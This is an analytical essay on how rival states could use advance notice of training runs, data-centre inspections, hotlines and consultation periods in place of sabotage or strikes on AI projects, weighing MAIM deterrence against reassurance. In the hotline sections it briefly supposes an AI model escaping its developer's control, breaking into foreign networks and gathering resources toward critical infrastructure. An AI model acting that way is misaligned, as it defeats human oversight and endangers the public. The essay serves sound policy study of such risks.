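# Shared warning arrangements as an alternative to unilateral strikes on AI projects

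## Strikes on AI projects and the arrangements proposed instead

Shared warning arrangements are agreements under which rival states tell each other about AI work that might cause alarm, and talk before acting on that alarm. They matter because a government that sees a rival's most advanced AI project as a threat to its own survival may consider sabotaging or bombing the project before it succeeds. The proposed arrangements are advance notice of large training runs, outside monitoring of data centres, hotlines, and an agreed period of consultation. Each would have to give a frightened government enough time and reason to call off an attack.

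### Training runs and where they happen

A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces an AI model. The developer starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers and feeds in text and other data, and software adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. The result is a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough chips can run the model.

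Compute refers to the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI models. The most advanced runs need many thousands of specialised chips, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Chips working on the same model have to exchange results constantly, which is easiest when they are close together on fast connections. Developers therefore put them in very large data centres with enough power and cooling to run them. For example, OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate project in Abu Dhabi in 2025. TechSpot describes a planned one-gigawatt cluster on a campus of ten square miles, and the first 200 megawatts could power roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips.

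A site of that size is hard to hide. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give the example of a hypothetical American crash programme in the desert, which rivals could easily watch by satellite. But AI projects may not stay concentrated at such sites. Barnett and Scher warn that a dangerous ability might one day need only a little further training on an existing model, and other states would then find it very hard to get any early warning.

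### Why a government might want to stop a run before it ends

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that if a state tries to build an AI system far more capable than anyone else's, other powers will act to disable the project rather than wait to see how it turns out. They give two reasons. A state that keeps control of such a system might use it to develop weapons that leave other states at its mercy, and a state that loses control of it would put every state in danger.

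The speed at which AI could advance adds to this fear. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that if AI systems took over AI research and made it even ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on controls built into AI chips, describes how a small early lead could grow quickly through this process and undermine both nuclear and conventional deterrents. This gives states that are behind a reason to act before the process starts.

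An attack on a data centre during a training run interrupts the work. Once the run is over, the developer can copy the model's weights elsewhere, and the copy survives the destruction of the building. The cutoff is not perfectly sharp, because developers also save interim copies during training. Still, a strike loses much of its value once the finished model leaves the site, so a government considering one faces a deadline set by its rival.

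It is uncertain whether leaders would strike AI projects. Barnett and Scher observe that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations, and that states have mostly sabotaged each other's projects in wartime. Still, the Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear work, and the United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's. Hendrycks and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, though it never attacked.

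### Preventive and preemptive strikes

A preventive strike is an attack, by sabotage, cyber means or force, meant to stop a danger that the attacker expects later. A preemptive strike answers an attack that seems imminent. Writers on AI often use the two words interchangeably, but the difference affects what an agreement can do. A state that believes missiles are about to be launched has only minutes or hours to act, which leaves little time for talks. A strike on a training run is preventive, because the run is not itself an attack, even if another state fears its result. The attacker can choose when to strike, so there is at least some time to talk first.

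Hendrycks and colleagues list the possible actions in order of severity, starting with espionage, which does no damage but shows a state what its rival is doing. Next is covert sabotage, which degrades a training run, followed by open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, bombs or missiles against the same targets, and finally wider war. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because the quieter methods would be enough. The term preventive strike covers everything from covert sabotage upwards.

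Data centres have already been attacked and threatened in wartime, though not to stop anyone from training a model. On 1 March 2026, while Iran was at war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks knocked out banking and payment services. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that a month later Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened the Stargate site by name, in a video that opened with a satellite view of it. Iran would strike the site if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure.

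Data centres would be vulnerable to preventive strikes for the same reasons they were vulnerable in these episodes. They are sprawling, visible and dependent on exposed equipment, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, and one analyst he quotes expects such attacks to become more common. RUSI judges it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used the buildings it hit, and adds that armed forces in general cannot reliably tell what a large commercial data centre is doing, or for whom. A government worried about a training run would face the same difficulty, with more at stake.

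### How decision time runs out

Decision time is the time a government has to investigate, talk and decide before a strike would come too late to achieve its aim. It equals L − P, where L is the time from the first sign of the rival's project until the rival can carry the finished weights out of the building, and P is the time the government needs to prepare the strike. The government knows P reasonably well because it can ask its own generals, but it can only estimate L.

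A hypothetical case illustrates the problem. Satellite images show a data centre that a rival state has just completed in a remote region, with power for about 100,000 chips. Nobody outside the rival's government knows what it is for. One adviser believes that a run meant to produce an automated AI researcher began there months ago and will end in 21 days. Another thinks that workers are still installing the chips and that any such run will take at least 180 more days to finish. A third thinks the site is a commercial cloud service. The armed forces need 10 days to prepare a strike.

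The government has 11 days to decide on the shortest estimate and 170 on the longer one. If the third adviser is right, there is nothing to decide. The intelligence service says it could settle the question in two weeks. Waiting would do little harm if the run has months to go, but would rule out a strike if the run ends in 21 days. The government therefore has to work to the most alarmed adviser's estimate, although nobody has shown that it is correct.

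An agreement between the two states could make the first sign appear earlier, which would lengthen L. It could also establish the run's purpose in two days, rather than the two weeks spying would take, leaving more time to respond. If the rival agreed to halt the run, the time available would stop running down. Barnett and Scher give a similar condition for a stable standoff, which is that states must be able to detect and respond to dangerous AI work within the "breakout time", the time its owner would need to complete it in secret.

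### The four arrangements

Most of the arrangements below are what diplomats call confidence-building measures, which are agreed exchanges of information or rules of conduct that make a rival's intentions easier to read without limiting its forces. Arms control is stronger because it sets limits. Barnett and Scher mention one example, in which countries would lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip plants, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expresses doubt that the time for AI arms control has come, and proposes that the leading AI countries use confidence-building measures to open up their military AI research.

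Advance notification means telling a rival beforehand about an activity it might misread. For AI, a government would report a large training run before it began, giving the location, the start date and some account of its size and purpose. In the hypothetical case, the worried government would have known about the site before its analysts found it, but it would have had only the rival's word for what went on inside.

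Monitoring applies to declared sites, meaning data centres whose location and purpose a government has reported to other parties. Inspectors from the rival state or a third party, or instruments that both sides trust, would check during a training run whether the work matched the declaration. These checks would cover only the declared sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a comparison of possible institutions for governing AI, suggests, however, that a joint project of the United States and its allies, monitored in this way, could also reassure adversaries that no secret clusters or training runs existed.

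An AI hotline, or incident channel, is a standing line between governments for warning each other of a serious event involving an AI system. Governments would mostly use it to report something that had already gone wrong, such as a model escaping its developer's control and entering foreign networks. A worried government could also use it to ask a question and get an answer the same day, if the other side chose to give one.

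A consultation period is a fixed time during which the parties must talk before either acts against the other's compute. A government would know how long its rival had to keep talking, counting from the day of the complaint. The effect of the period depends heavily on whether it includes a standstill, which is a halt to the disputed work. If the run continued during 14 days of talks, the 11 days in the invented case would run out before the talks ended, whereas a standstill would leave all 11 days unused. Because a standstill temporarily limits what a state may do, it is more demanding than a confidence-building measure normally is.

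### What exists in December 2026

Governments have started on one of the four. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. The White House account, in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), both confirm this. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But in mid-November The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) still described the alert line as something the coming dialogue would create. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved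 in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Judging by the September reports and AsiaOne's account of Shenzhen, notification, monitoring and consultation are only proposals for AI. None of these reports mentions a promise to announce training runs to a rival, to admit its inspectors to data centres, or to consult before striking. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear what notifications the two sides would give each other, so the channel could still lead to some form of notice. A private offer, or one from another government, might well not appear in news reports about two summits.

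### Three views of what warning can do

Hendrycks and colleagues hold that warning should support a threat of sabotage. Under the regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable the projects involved, and openness about data centres helps states spare the harmless ones.

Others hope that warning and consultation could replace strikes, because a government that knows what its rival is doing and can count on talks may never order an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could credibly promise not to abuse a decisive lead in AI, offers some support for this view. It suggests that reassurance might keep adversaries' concern below the level at which they would start a preventive conflict.

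The sceptical view is that shared warning does not remove the motive for a strike. A government that understands a rival's project well may fear it more as a result. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concedes that the incentive to act first could persist even under a comprehensive agreement enforced by hardware in the chips.

These views differ on four questions. Can a state announce a training run in a way its rival can rely on? Does monitoring declared sites reassure the rival or show it where to strike? Would governments that distrust each other use a hotline in a crisis and keep to rules of conduct the rest of the time? Would a consultation period hold once one side believed time was short, and would it last long enough to change the decision? There is little experience of such agreements for AI, so most of the evidence has to come from older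 ones: notices of missile launches, the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, the crisis hotlines, and treaties that oblige their parties to consult.

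## The view that warning should support a threat of sabotage

MAIM borrows its name from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still hit back. MAIM differs in timing, because a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeded, without waiting for the rival to attack anyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which defends the original proposal against its critics, compares such sabotage with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit where Khoja is a researcher.

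### The steps of the argument

The argument starts from Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that rival states fear the leader in AI will use superintelligence against them or lose control of it. Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja expect both dangers to arise from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. Humans would have little oversight of this process, so even the leading state's allies would have reason to fear a loss of control.

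According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, it remains deeply uncertain whether AI technology could let one state dominate the others, although security officials may worry about this more as AI improves. That worry is enough for the deterrence argument, because a government that believes a rival's training run threatens its survival has a motive to stop the run, whether or not the belief is true.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that AI projects are easy to disrupt. They point to data centres too large and hot to bury easily, lax security at most AI laboratories, and supply chains for advanced chips that a powerful state could block for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only with time and money it would rather put into the race.

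Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will threaten disruption because they have both the motive and the means. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more doubtful. They think leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They consider a strike more likely if the rival's AI systems were evidently improving themselves in a runaway process. If they are right, the threat becomes most believable at a late stage, when leaders have the least time to decide.

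The last step is that the threat will deter. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation dispute this, arguing in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote that a state loses its project whether it halts the project itself or has it sabotaged. Suppose success is worth V to the developer, giving up is worth nothing, and sabotage works with probability q. If sabotage ends the project and does no other harm, racing is worth (1 − q)V, which is never less than zero, so the developer may as well race. The threat deters only if sabotage also does further harm C, such as wasted investment or a wider conflict, and qC is greater than (1 − q)V. If sabotage works nine times in ten, C must exceed a ninth of V, which is a high bar if V is the value of dominance over every other state.

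Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a rival who races regardless. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research. It might also choose safer methods if other states threatened only the most dangerous methods, above all the intelligence recursion. And a rival that continued through several rounds of pressure would have shown its intentions. These effects are real, but they provide delay and information, which is less than the deterrence implied by the name MAIM.

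### What warning does in this scheme

Hendrycks and colleagues want openness about data centres because a state that threatens sabotage needs to know what to target. They call for inspections and see the threat as the way to get them, because a government that fears for its data centres has a reason to show that they are harmless.

In the hypothetical case of the remote site with 100,000 chips, the worried government would announce that it might disrupt the site unless it could learn the site's purpose. If the site were a commercial cloud service, the rival could protect it by allowing an inspection. A refusal would raise suspicion but prove little, since companies and militaries keep secrets for many reasons.

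Hendrycks and colleagues pair measures a state can take alone with measures states can take together. To find out about a rival's project, a state can spy on it, or the two can agree on verification, meaning checks that show whether each is keeping its word. To stop a project, a state can sabotage it, or the two can set up a joint off-switch, an agreed means of shutting the work down. Barnett and Scher put a similar idea more bluntly, asking what the palatable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be.

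A joint off-switch would give the government in the hypothetical case more time to decide. If it could halt the run within an hour, it would have almost 21 days to investigate and talk on the shortest estimate, instead of 11. However, it would have to be sure that the switch would work even if the rival wanted the run to continue.

The state making the threat also warns the state that might provoke it. Hendrycks and colleagues want the escalation ladder, the sequence of responses from espionage up to wider war, to be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the steps and knows that the other knows them. Otherwise the target state might mistake a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply for the start of a general war.

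Barnett and Scher would add that the ladder should have no large jumps in severity, that each side should know which violations lead to which step, and that there should be a clear way back down. They also ask which emergency channels could help prevent escalation. The hotline could be one, since a government could use it to explain that it had attacked one data centre and intended nothing more.

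The lower steps of the ladder are poorly suited to giving warning. If covert sabotage degrades a training run and the developer blames a software fault, the sabotage has delayed the project without warning him. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited attacks to show that a line has been crossed, but they also argue that deterrence does not depend on anyone tracing the attacker. The general expectation of sabotage may discourage a developer even if he cannot identify the saboteur. But he cannot learn from a particular attack which activity to stop unless he recognises it as an attack and can guess the reason for it.

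People disagree about how exact the lines should be. Hendrycks and Khoja say, for example, that disruption would be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation of AI without human help, but they do not think every line needs to be this precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test what counts as sufficient. States could start with loose terms and clarify them through continuing talks.

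Public policy does not yet provide such a ladder. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists the lack of a national deterrence strategy as a significant gap for the United States. The strategy it proposes would cover theft of model weights and attacks on American AI infrastructure, with responses such as sanctions, but not American sabotage of foreign projects. It would have a detailed classified part and a short, deliberately less specific public part.

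### The condition about breakout time

Barnett and Scher examine a wider version of the same standoff, which they call the "Threat of Sabotage" scenario. In this scenario, AI progress stalls because each country expects the others to interfere with any project that goes too far. The countries don't need a treaty, and they may never carry out an attack.

Their condition for stability is D + P < B, where B is the breakout time, D is the time before a rival notices the secret work, and P is the time needed to prepare a strike. The rival's decision time is the remainder, B − D − P, so the condition requires decision time to be greater than zero.

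Suppose, for illustration, that secret work takes 60 days, a rival's spies notice it on day 40, and a strike takes 10 days to prepare. The rival then has 10 days to talk and decide. An agreement that revealed the work on day 5 would give it 45 days. But if better algorithms cut the work to 35 days, the spies would notice it only after it was finished, too late for a threat to stop it.

Barnett and Scher say that better visibility, greater ability to sabotage, and longer breakout times would make the standoff more stable. Visibility complicates security, because a project's defences must keep terrorists from stealing the model weights while still letting rival governments see inside and interfere. States could ease this problem by openly granting each other access, much as the Treaty on Open Skies allowed its members to fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. The ability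 to sabotage may also decline with use, because each attack shows the victim a weakness to repair, and the number of usable methods could fall towards zero.

They argue most strongly for early agreements that deal with secrecy. Governments could ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines, or begin tracking the location of all AI chips. They warn that without such steps, countries may be unable to trust each other not to run undetectable secret projects. Delay makes this harder to fix, because if some chips vanish before a register begins, nobody can show that it is complete.

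Barnett and Scher do not recommend the standoff as a lasting arrangement and prefer an internationally enforced halt. They rate the standoff's risk of war as high, and they point out that states that no longer feared each other might still rush to build dangerous AI for economic reasons. They value the standoff's monitoring partly because it could also support a halt.

### Missing a danger or misreading ordinary work

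Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states will often be wrong about what their rivals are doing. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was actually preparing a national cloud computing service. That mistake would lead to sabotage and perhaps retaliation. Analysts might also overlook a powerful new model design, leading the United States to respond too late.

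He gives several reasons to expect such errors. Chips and data centres are visible, but they are a poor measure of progress when better algorithms can replace them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model it had developed for much less than leading American models cost. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies or inspectors to follow, and in many laboratories at once. Espionage creates a separate problem, because an agent who measures a rival's progress can also steal the methods behind it.

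Arnold describes a spiral of uncertainty in which each government expects the other to attack if it believes a breakthrough is near, and so decides to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks. They blame this on the race to superintelligence, and argue that MAIM's inspections, talks and known escalation ladder would make the race less dangerous. They also answer a related objection about speed from David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, where Barnett and Scher work. Abecassis warns that an intelligence recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time to act. If there were too little time, they say, better monitoring would let states draw their red lines earlier.

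The reply works for errors that governments would make anyway. It is weaker against the spiral, which starts when each side believes the other will attack. Hendrycks and Khoja have to assume that states would believe this even without their scheme, which would then only bring order to an existing threat. If Rendall and colleagues are right that governments would hesitate to strike a nuclear-armed rival over AI, openly adopting a policy of sabotage could create some of the fear it is meant to manage.

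### A threat that grows more violent

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that if cyberattacks and covert sabotage became ineffective, deterrence would depend on missiles alone. Those methods could fail against a project close to AGI (artificial general intelligence), which they define as AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. Such a project might use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix its own security flaws, and a government that valued the project would guard the buildings and watch the staff.

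A mistake would do far more harm if warning supported a threat of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. To keep its threat credible, the state considers firing missiles at the building, which risks nuclear war. They add that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers on every side already understand it, and there may always be one who does not.

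Hendrycks and Khoja's partial answer is that states should not protect AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a state did so anyway and refused inspections and talks, others would know it was seeking dominance. But developers have good reasons to improve security that are unrelated to dominance. Barnett and Scher want strong protection against thieves, and the same measures could keep out a rival's cyber command. An agreement would have to specify which defences were acceptable, or each improvement could look like preparation for a breakout.

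Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence. An unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot say whether a race or deterrence would raise it more. They think a standoff could give safety research more time, though probably only for a while, because more efficient algorithms and chips will eventually make the giant data centres unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe MAIM as temporary. They hope it will last for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence based on verification.

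### Why its supporters would keep the threat

Supporters of this view would welcome notices, inspections and hotlines, but they argue that these could not prevent strikes or restrain AI projects if states gave up the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any AI treaty that has no threat of force behind it, since each would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will not hurry to accept inspections "without a strong cause", and that fear of sabotage would give them one.

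The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026 is a poor test of this claim, because reporting an accident is a much smaller concession than opening data centres to inspection. Arrangements that would expose or delay a project its owner badly wants to finish are a harder test. On this view, without the threat of sabotage, a rival could send a misleading notice of a training run, turn inspectors away, and use a consultation period to finish the work.

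## The view that warning and consultation could take the place of strikes

The case for replacing strikes with warning and consultation begins with the risk that governments would strike in error. A government might mistake a commercial data centre for a bid for dominance, or wrongly expect its rival to strike first. Accurate, timely information would remove the reason for either attack. People can hold this view without assuming that rivals trust each other, but they must assume that a large share of the strikes governments might consider would be mistakes and that the rival could often prove it.

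### Attacking for fear of being attacked

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Thomas Schelling (1958), an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, asked whether two rivals who both preferred peace could still attack each other out of fear. The paper became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, reissued as Schelling (1980). The chapter begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave and the householder would rather let him, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

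Schelling then tested whether this kind of fear reinforces itself. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, suffering one is worth −0.5, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also knows that the other might attack irrationally or by accident. If the chance of this is 0.2 on both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so neither side chooses to attack. Knowing that the other side is also worried makes no difference. Once the chance on either side passes 0.5, both attack. For calm leaders who know the risks, then, fear does not build up gradually. But a small reassurance could still matter a great deal if it moved the risk from just above the threshold to just below it.

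The spiral does appear when leaders are nervous or depend on a warning system that makes mistakes. Radar operators may mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft, or the reverse. A more frightened government will tell them to act on weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely. Its rival then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence. Both would be safer if they both required stronger evidence, but neither can see what standard the other is using. Schelling therefore thought that a rich state might gain by paying to improve its rival's warning system.

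Intelligence agencies that watch foreign data centres are a warning system of this kind, and a poor one if Arnold is right that AI progress is hard to observe. A state that shares information about its own data centres improves its rival's warning system, which could make a false alarm less likely. The comparison is limited because the rivals in the 1958 paper fear only an attack, while a state watching a training run also fears what will happen if the run succeeds. Ending the fear of a first strike would therefore remove only part of the state's motive to strike.

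### When a strike would pay

A calculation with invented numbers shows how information could affect the rest of the motive to strike. Suppose a government loses 20 by striking, counting retaliation and the risk of a wider war, and loses 100 if a rival's real bid for dominance goes unstopped. Suppose also that a strike succeeds half the time. Let p be the chance that the rival's project is a real bid. The government's expected loss is 100p if it waits and 20 + 50p if it strikes, because half of the real bids survive the attack. Striking gives the smaller expected loss only if p is greater than 0.4.

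| What the government has learned | Chance of a real bid | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous sign | 0.5 | 50 | 45 |
| A checked declaration that reassures it | 0.1 | 10 | 25 |
| A check that alarms it | 0.9 | 90 | 65 |

If the government has only the ambiguous sign, it strikes, although it gains just 5. If a check is reassuring, a strike would leave it 15 worse off. If the check instead raises the chance of a real bid to 0.9, the advantage of striking grows from 5 to 25.

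Schelling's rule for his own problem gives the same threshold. He compares the loss from attacking wrongly with the loss from wrongly holding back. Here, the loss from attacking wrongly is 20. The loss from wrongly holding back is 30, because a government facing a real bid expects to lose 100 if it waits and 70 if it strikes. The government should therefore strike once the odds of a real bid are better than 20 to 30, meaning a chance above 0.4.

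Suppose that governments meet the ambiguous sign 100 times, and that 50 of the projects are real bids. Without checks, they strike every time and hit 50 harmless projects. With checks as good as those in the table, 50 cases turn out reassuring and 50 alarming. The governments strike in the 50 alarming cases and hit five harmless projects. They call off the other 50 strikes, which spares 45 harmless projects but lets five real bids pass.

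The 45 strikes on real bids still go ahead, because information prevents only mistaken strikes. It can even cause a new strike. A government that first put the chance at 0.3 would have waited, but an alarming check would raise its estimate above the threshold for striking.

What warning could achieve therefore depends on what share of the projects that frighten governments are harmless, which nobody can measure in advance. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, gives some reasons to expect frequent mistakes. In it, Karl Mueller of RAND describes attacks meant to halt a rival's "real or imagined progress", and argues that leaders' beliefs about how close a rival is to AGI matter more for stability than the true rate of progress. He adds that Chinese leaders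 might be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then make better use of it themselves. In that case, an American government that expected a Chinese strike would be wrong.

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about AI, more than its power, would cause miscalculation. She thinks the most dangerous period comes before AGI arrives, when no state knows what its rivals have built. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

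Kreps concludes that fast, visible progress would be safer than a long period of secrecy. Miles Brundage disagrees, because he expects companies and governments to cut corners on safety in a fast race. Speed shortens the ambiguous period, but it also gives a government that is considering a strike less time to decide. Kreps's argument for visibility is more useful for preventing strikes than the argument for speed.

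### Proving innocence

A rival's word would not be enough to lower the chance of a real bid for dominance from 0.5 to 0.1, because a state making such a bid could send the same reassuring message. Schelling similarly argues that a government wrongly suspected of launching an attack has to show, in time, facts about its forces that would be hard to reconcile with one.

He distinguishes inspection meant to catch a state that is hiding something from inspection that lets an innocent state prove its innocence. The second kind is often easier because the state under suspicion wants the inspectors to succeed. For example, it might be very hard to build a radar network that always detects a sneak attack, but bombers on an innocent flight could deliberately fly where the other side's radar would see them. Similarly, the operator of a commercial data centre could open it to inspectors if its government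 feared an attack.

Routine inspection mostly relies on finding nothing suspicious over a long period. A crisis doesn't allow time for that, so governments need positive evidence of what the other side is doing. Schelling therefore recommended building more inspection capacity than everyday work required. If the superpowers agreed to suspend nuclear tests, he wanted them to choose inspectors and equipment that could also help in an acute military crisis. Similarly, states that had agreed to monitor a few declared sites could keep a team ready to visit a disputed one.

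Governments would also need to prepare for the talks. Schelling discusses a case raised by the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, in which false radar signals send the bombers of both superpowers towards each other over the Arctic. The governments would have hours at most to find a way of turning the bombers round that gave neither side a dangerous advantage during the withdrawal, and each would have to see the other complying. Schelling thought they should work out beforehand what to propose and how to verify compliance.

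A consultation period over a training run would give the two sides days, but the same problem could use them up. In the hypothetical case of the newly discovered site, they could spend all 11 available days arguing about what would prove that the site was a commercial cloud service. If they had settled that question a year earlier, the rival could start producing the evidence on the first day.

In work with colleagues, Kreps suggests a moderate openness that would let other governments follow test results and the scale of training without seeing a model's design. Governments could track compute, audit hardware and measure energy use to check what they were told. She admits that a state that opened up while its rival kept secrets could put itself at a disadvantage, so she suggests opening up step by step.

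### What the existing proposals cover

Several researchers have proposed specific channels and agreements based on this general idea. All of these proposals come from outside government, unlike the agreed US-China incident channel.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports an early list of proposals from a workshop held by OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The participants suggested crisis hotlines, the sharing of incident reports, published accounts of what each model can do, labels for AI-made content, joint exercises, and shared datasets and tests. They wanted to reduce human rights abuses, the spread of unconventional weapons, and escalation caused by misperception. They left open what would count as an incident and why anyone would report one accurately. They also warned that adversaries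 may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. The same problem would affect declarations about training runs.

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) describes two situations in which a direct line could help. In the first, an American autonomous weapon loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and American officers want Chinese forces to know that the weapon's actions are unintended. In the second, China learns that an advanced model in a third country has begun gathering resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing may then have only minutes to respond together.

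Ruhl suggests an agreement modelled on the American-Soviet accidents agreement of 1971, which covered nuclear accidents and warnings of planned missile launches. An AI version could require notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. These notices would make it more relevant to preventive strikes than a hotline for accidents alone.

The most developed institution is the one designed by Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Their dialogue would have four functions:

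- developing shared definitions of AI risks and incidents
- exchanging information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
- setting up procedures for notifying the other side of an incident
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Godek and Elmgren base the design on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They think such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The first function would address the question the 2023 workshop left open. The fourth function is consultation that begins only after something has gone wrong, unlike a consultation period before a strike.

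Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests a simpler start, in which agencies in China and the United States name emergency contact points that could later grow into a fuller crisis system. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. She worries that one government will mistake a technical failure, such as a false warning or an unintended cyber operation, for a deliberate attack and retaliate before it learns the truth. She also points out that most of the expertise on advanced AI is in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to act. An official answering an emergency call might therefore be unable to explain what a model was doing without help from its developer.

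MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026) proposes an even more modest dialogue. Technical experts from the two governments would regularly compare how they test for and reduce risks such as hacking, weapons development and unreliable software. Each side might also promise to contact the other between meetings if something urgent happened. The two sides would not bargain, and they would discuss red lines only after building some trust. The proposal is cautious partly because of the May 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into trade disputes.

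### From accidents to fear of success

Most of these proposals deal with accidents and misuse, where agreement is probably easiest because neither government wants terrorists to use AI or a model to escape its developer's control. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found shared concerns, including the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms.

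Better communication about accidents could prevent some strikes. If a model escaped from a data centre and broke into another country's networks, that country might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack and strike the data centre. A call explaining the accident, with technical details that the country could check, might prevent the strike.

The same arrangements are harder to apply when a government fears its rival's success. Both governments usually gain if the truth comes out after an accident, but when one fears that the other's training run will succeed, the truth can make matters worse. A message that the run is on schedule and fully under control would ease the fear of an accident but confirm the fear of dominance. The worried government would want to know what its rival meant to do with the finished model, and sensors in a data centre cannot measure that.

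The proposals are also too narrow for this purpose as they stand. MacCarthy and Schonander would limit the talks to technical problems that both sides recognise, which leaves little room for asking what a suspicious site is for. Ruhl comes closer by proposing advance notification of training runs, but does not say what the notices should contain. Regular contact might still make harder questions easier to raise later, because officials would know whom to call and have some agreed terms to use.

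### Reassurance and resilience in place of sabotage

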